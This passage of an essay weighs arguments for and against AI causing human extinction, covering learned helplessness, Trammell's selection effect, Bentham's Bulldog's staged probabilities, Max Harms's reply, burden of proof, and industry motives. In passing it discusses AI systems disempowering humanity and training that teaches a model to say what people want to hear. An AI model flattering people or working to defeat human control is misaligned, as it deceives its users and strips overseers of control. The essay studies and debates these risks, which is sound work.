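The same essay quotes Gary Drescher's distinction between countering an argument, by giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, and invalidating it, by finding the step that fails. A critic who says that people have survived every previous technology has countered the extinction argument. A defender can answer by repeating the original argument, and the two can repeat themselves forever. Finding the step that fails would end the exchange, although the extinction argument's conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

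Allowing the shift too freely is dangerous because a fanatic can use it against any evidence. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares a Christian's faith to the memory of a man who knows he didn't commit a crime, despite convincing evidence that he did. Someone just as sure that AI will be fine, or that it will kill everyone, could reject every experiment in the same way.

### Clever arguments and failed prophecies

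Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, defends distrusting a whole kind of argument. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The books seemed obviously right, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle only by reading other crackpots, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should just believe the professors.

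The reasoning is sound as a matter of probability. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 1% chance and then hears a convincing argument for it. If arguments for true claims in this field convince her 90% of the time and arguments for false ones 60%, her probability should rise only to 1.5%. If arguments for false claims convinced her 10% of the time, it should rise to 8.3%. If arguments for true and false claims convinced her equally often, her probability shouldn't change.

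Doctors behave similarly when they ignore an exciting new study and wait for many others to confirm it. Alexander also mentions arguments that he has never heard anyone refute coherently and that nobody he has met fully lives by, such as the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation.

A reader who knows her own limits should be wary of the extinction argument because it is long, it concerns a field she may not understand, and its supporters have had decades to polish it. She can reasonably decline to become much more worried about extinction just because she lost a debate with one of them.

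But this policy leaves her with the probability she started with, and she still needs a basis for that. Alexander could defer to historians because they agreed that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers disagree about extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally mistaken. Someone who deferred to the researchers surveyed in 2023 would put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at around 5%, and someone who deferred to the superforecasters would put extinction at 0.38%, so neither would be dismissing the risk.

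Learned helplessness applies only to arguments, not to observations. It gives no reason to doubt that Hugging Face was attacked, but it can apply to the inference from that attack to extinction. Alexander limits his own helplessness to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He acknowledges in the Slate Star Codex essay that although people who never learn to distrust clever arguments are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

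Failed prophecies show that people often predict doom when none is coming, so the fact that someone is predicting it now is weak evidence that it is coming. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in October 1844, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. But these failures don't lower the probability that the other evidence supports. Miller's mistake about scripture, for example, has no connection with how training shapes an AI system.

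Collections of old warnings can also mislead, because a warning isn't always a prediction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) quotes an earlier writer who regretted that people had made swords before ploughshares and asked whether we would reform or follow the Gadarene swine to perdition. He gave no date and allowed that people might change, so the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove him wrong. The extinction argument most resembles warnings that set out a mechanism, and some of those, such as the one about ozone, were right.

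### Whether critics have engaged

Defenders often reply that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that people who do engage tend to become worried. The economist Philip Trammell explains why this pattern can occur even when an argument is bad (quoted in Noosphere89, 2025, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, LessWrong).

In Trammell's account, people hear a first round of arguments for a strange claim. Those who find the arguments unconvincing leave, and the rest stay for the next round. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, because those who were unconvinced have left.

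Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument with six steps. Each step convinces 80% of those who hear it, and the rest stop listening. By the end, 262 people accept the conclusion and 738 have rejected one of the steps. But the 262 are 80% of the 328 who reached the last step, which can make it look as though people who study the argument closely usually accept it. If everyone had stayed to the end and judged each step in the same way, about three-quarters would still have rejected the argument.

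Considering the critics one at a time can also mislead the believers. Each critic gives a reason for rejecting a particular step, but most people who heard that step accepted it. A believer can therefore find a majority against each critic, although the critics together outnumber the believers almost three to one.

None of this makes the conclusion false, since the same thing would happen with a sound argument that some people misjudged. But it does make agreement among those who have studied the extinction argument most closely much weaker evidence than it seems. In a comment under the post, Noosphere89 quotes a tweet by 1a3orn arguing that an abrasive leader can strengthen the filter, because fewer people who disagree will keep reading and object.

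Raemon, another commenter, says he was persuaded over about four years, partly by reading the critics. Many of them didn't seem to understand the main points, which made him trust their opinions less. That is reasonable if his standard for understanding is sound. But we would also expect him to have this impression under Trammell's account, because someone who has accepted the first five steps will tend to think that anyone who rejected the second has missed the point. Noosphere89 replies that bad criticism is only limited evidence for the argument.

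A fairer test would choose people regardless of their interest in AI and have them hear every argument. The 2022 forecasting tournament came closer to this than most debates do, because its superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy in predicting other kinds of events. They may have been wrong about AI, but they spent months debating people who were more worried, so it is hard to say that they never engaged with the arguments.

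### Low priors and missing evidence

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who writes under that name, did engage. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and gave probabilities for five ways in which things could go well, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%)
- more sophisticated methods do (70%)
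- people see a near miss and shut the systems down (60%)
- the systems can't defeat humanity anyway (20%)

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. This figure covers permanent loss of power as well as death, and he adds a separate 8% for people misusing AI. He considers himself an optimist, yet he thinks the situation is dire and encourages readers to work on alignment. A person can therefore reject the book title's claim of near-certainty without dismissing the risk.

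Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had committed the "multiple stage fallacy". This is Yudkowsky's name for a bias in which splitting an argument into more steps lowers the estimated probability of its conclusion. Carlsmith tried to check for it in his own estimate. Harms points out that the same method can also produce a high estimate of the risk. Someone could put humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at 99% in each of the next hundred years, because that feels reasonable, and get a 63% chance of extinction.

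Naming a fallacy doesn't refute an estimate, however. Bentham's Bulldog had said that each figure assumed the earlier failures, so Harms still had to show which figures were wrong. He tries to do this, arguing, for instance, that training a system on human approval teaches it to say what people want to hear, and that a system trained by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery. He later added that he may have misread which training methods Bentham's Bulldog had in mind, in which case much of that section fails.

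They also disagreed about missing evidence. Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book doesn't justify extreme pessimism. Harms called it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive, since "that's a problem with your body of evidence", not with the idea.

This is partly right. If a person gives a claim a 1% chance, hears a weak argument for it and still gives it about 1%, she disbelieves it because her prior was low, not because the argument was weak. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to have found evidence if the claim were true. Before telescopes, nobody could have seen moons around Jupiter, so not seeing them was no reason to think that Jupiter had none.

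She still need not believe the claim or keep quiet about the gap. "There isn't enough evidence to believe this" is a good criticism of someone who asserts the claim as fact. A failed attempt at persuasion can even count against the claim. Suppose the claim starts at a probability of 10%, and a book by its leading advocates would have a 50% chance of containing convincing evidence if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false. If the book contains none, the claim's probability should fall to about 6.5%. Harms says the book is a short introduction for the public, which is a reason to expect less evidence in it. If the 50% should be 25%, the claim's probability falls only to 9.4%.

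Harms is also right that a charge of overconfidence doesn't refute the book's thesis. But many readers rely on Yudkowsky and Soares's testimony, so it matters to them whether the two men's confidence is reliable. Harms explains that their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any, which readers can't easily check. He sensibly concedes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as the two men has made a mistake.

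Defenders sometimes reject evidence in the same way they accuse critics of rejecting it. Harms writes that even if tests found no misbehaviour and everything seemed fine, he wouldn't believe that language models were aligned, because human values are complex and fragile. He may have good reasons for so strong a prior, but he is letting a general theory outweigh what he would observe, as Moore's followers do. Like them, he should explain to critics where his confidence comes from. He also praises Bentham's Bulldog for a mood of alarm that he finds missing in most sceptics, but a critic who doesn't share that alarm could still be right about premise 3.

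### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, any more than people could foresee those of the printing press. He concluded that extinction from AI was a distant possibility, like every other specific future. Alexander replied by describing the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers spotted an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth, he argued, we would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

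Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety. Cowen's point about specific futures also depends on how finely one divides them. Any detailed story about AI is improbable, including one in which humanity flourishes. "Everyone dies" and "people survive" each cover a vast number of stories, and we can't learn which is more likely by counting them. The same objection defeats the pessimistic argument that most possible futures have no humans in them.

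Defenders of the extinction argument sometimes point out that nobody has proved superintelligence safe, and conclude that we should expect a disaster until somebody does. This doesn't follow, because ignorance doesn't imply danger. A critic can answer that nobody has proved superintelligence dangerous, but then each side is treating its own view as correct by default.

The burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for action than as a rule for belief. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it, because they profit from it, are in the best position to test it, and might kill people if they are wrong about it. The rule doesn't imply that an untested medicine is probably poisonous. A government could put the same burden on AI developers for the same reasons, and someone who thought extinction very unlikely could support that. The rule would not be evidence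 for premise 7 (disempowerment ends in everyone's death).

The standard would also have to be one that a developer could meet. Nobody can prove that a medicine will never harm anyone, so regulators ask for trials and accept some risk. Requiring proof that no future AI system will ever kill everyone would amount to a permanent ban, and people who want such a ban should argue for it openly.

### Motives

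In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, November 2026), the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, caused such a panic. Coxon's warning wasn't new, and Ball is dismayed that the press showed so little interest in where it came from. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. He writes that the real answer to them is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

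The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar charge. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her view that the companies' warnings are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

It is reasonable to trust people less when they have something to gain. Brecka discusses an example from McBrayer, who advises buyers to be sceptical of a used-car salesman because the salesman wants the highest price he can get. His interests are a reason to doubt him even if he knows more about cars than anyone else on the lot.

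Unlike the salesman, AI companies are warning people about their own product. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries usually downplayed risks, and that talking up the danger would be risky because it invites regulation. Bender would answer that the warning also advertises the product, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. Both effects are plausible, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

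If Ball and Bender are right that company leaders would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, then the warnings aren't evidence either way. A listener should return to what she thought before she heard them, but she shouldn't become less worried than she was then. The warnings would be evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to give them when there was no danger than when there was, which would be a strange assumption.

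The commercial motive also can't explain where the argument came from. In 1965 Good wrote about machines that design better machines, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before there was a chatbot industry. Hinton left Google to speak more freely. The motive may well explain why newspapers now give the argument so much space.

If Ball is right that the industry believes its own myth, its leaders are sincere, but they may still be biased, because people tend to overrate the importance of something they have spent years building. The same kind of suspicion applies to Jensen Huang, who sells chips, to Marc Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, and to the founders of Mechanize, whose business is automation. Defenders who dismiss these critics because of their financial interests are using Ball's argument against the other side, and it has the same limits there.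 Whether Mechanize's points about gradient descent are sound doesn't depend on who made them.

### Distraction and priorities

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

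Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and caused the fear. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already powerful, and academics and civil-society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Companies also talk about present problems. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, the chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risks.

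Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", though they accept that there may be some distraction. For example, a regulator worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A reader who discounts OpenAI's warnings because of its interests should consider that too, and then check the evidence, which is mostly public. The main weakness of the evidence is that nearly all of it dates from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether the uproar over Coxon pushed other problems aside in 2026.

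Even if warnings about AI extinction were proven to distract people from other problems, that wouldn't make extinction less likely. News of an approaching asteroid would distract people from bad housing whether or not the asteroid was going to hit.

According to what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, we already have good reasons to restrain such people, and doing so would also remove the risk of extinction, so there is little need to study machine takeovers separately.

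Reducing human weakness could lower the probability of extinction, because a company that tests its products properly is less likely to release a dangerous one. But to know which kinds of carelessness matter most, someone has to study how an AI takeover might happen. The premise about human weakness may also be true only in a trivial sense. If every harm from technology counts as a result of human weakness, even the combined effect of researchers who each acted sensibly, then the advice to reduce weakness is too vague to act on. People may also be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough or soon enough.

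Someone can prioritise other problems without refuting a premise of the argument. She might accept Carlsmith's original 5% estimate and still spend her career on biased medical software, because she knows how to fix it and has no idea how to align a superintelligence. That is a good reason, and it doesn't require her to call the extinction claim science fiction.
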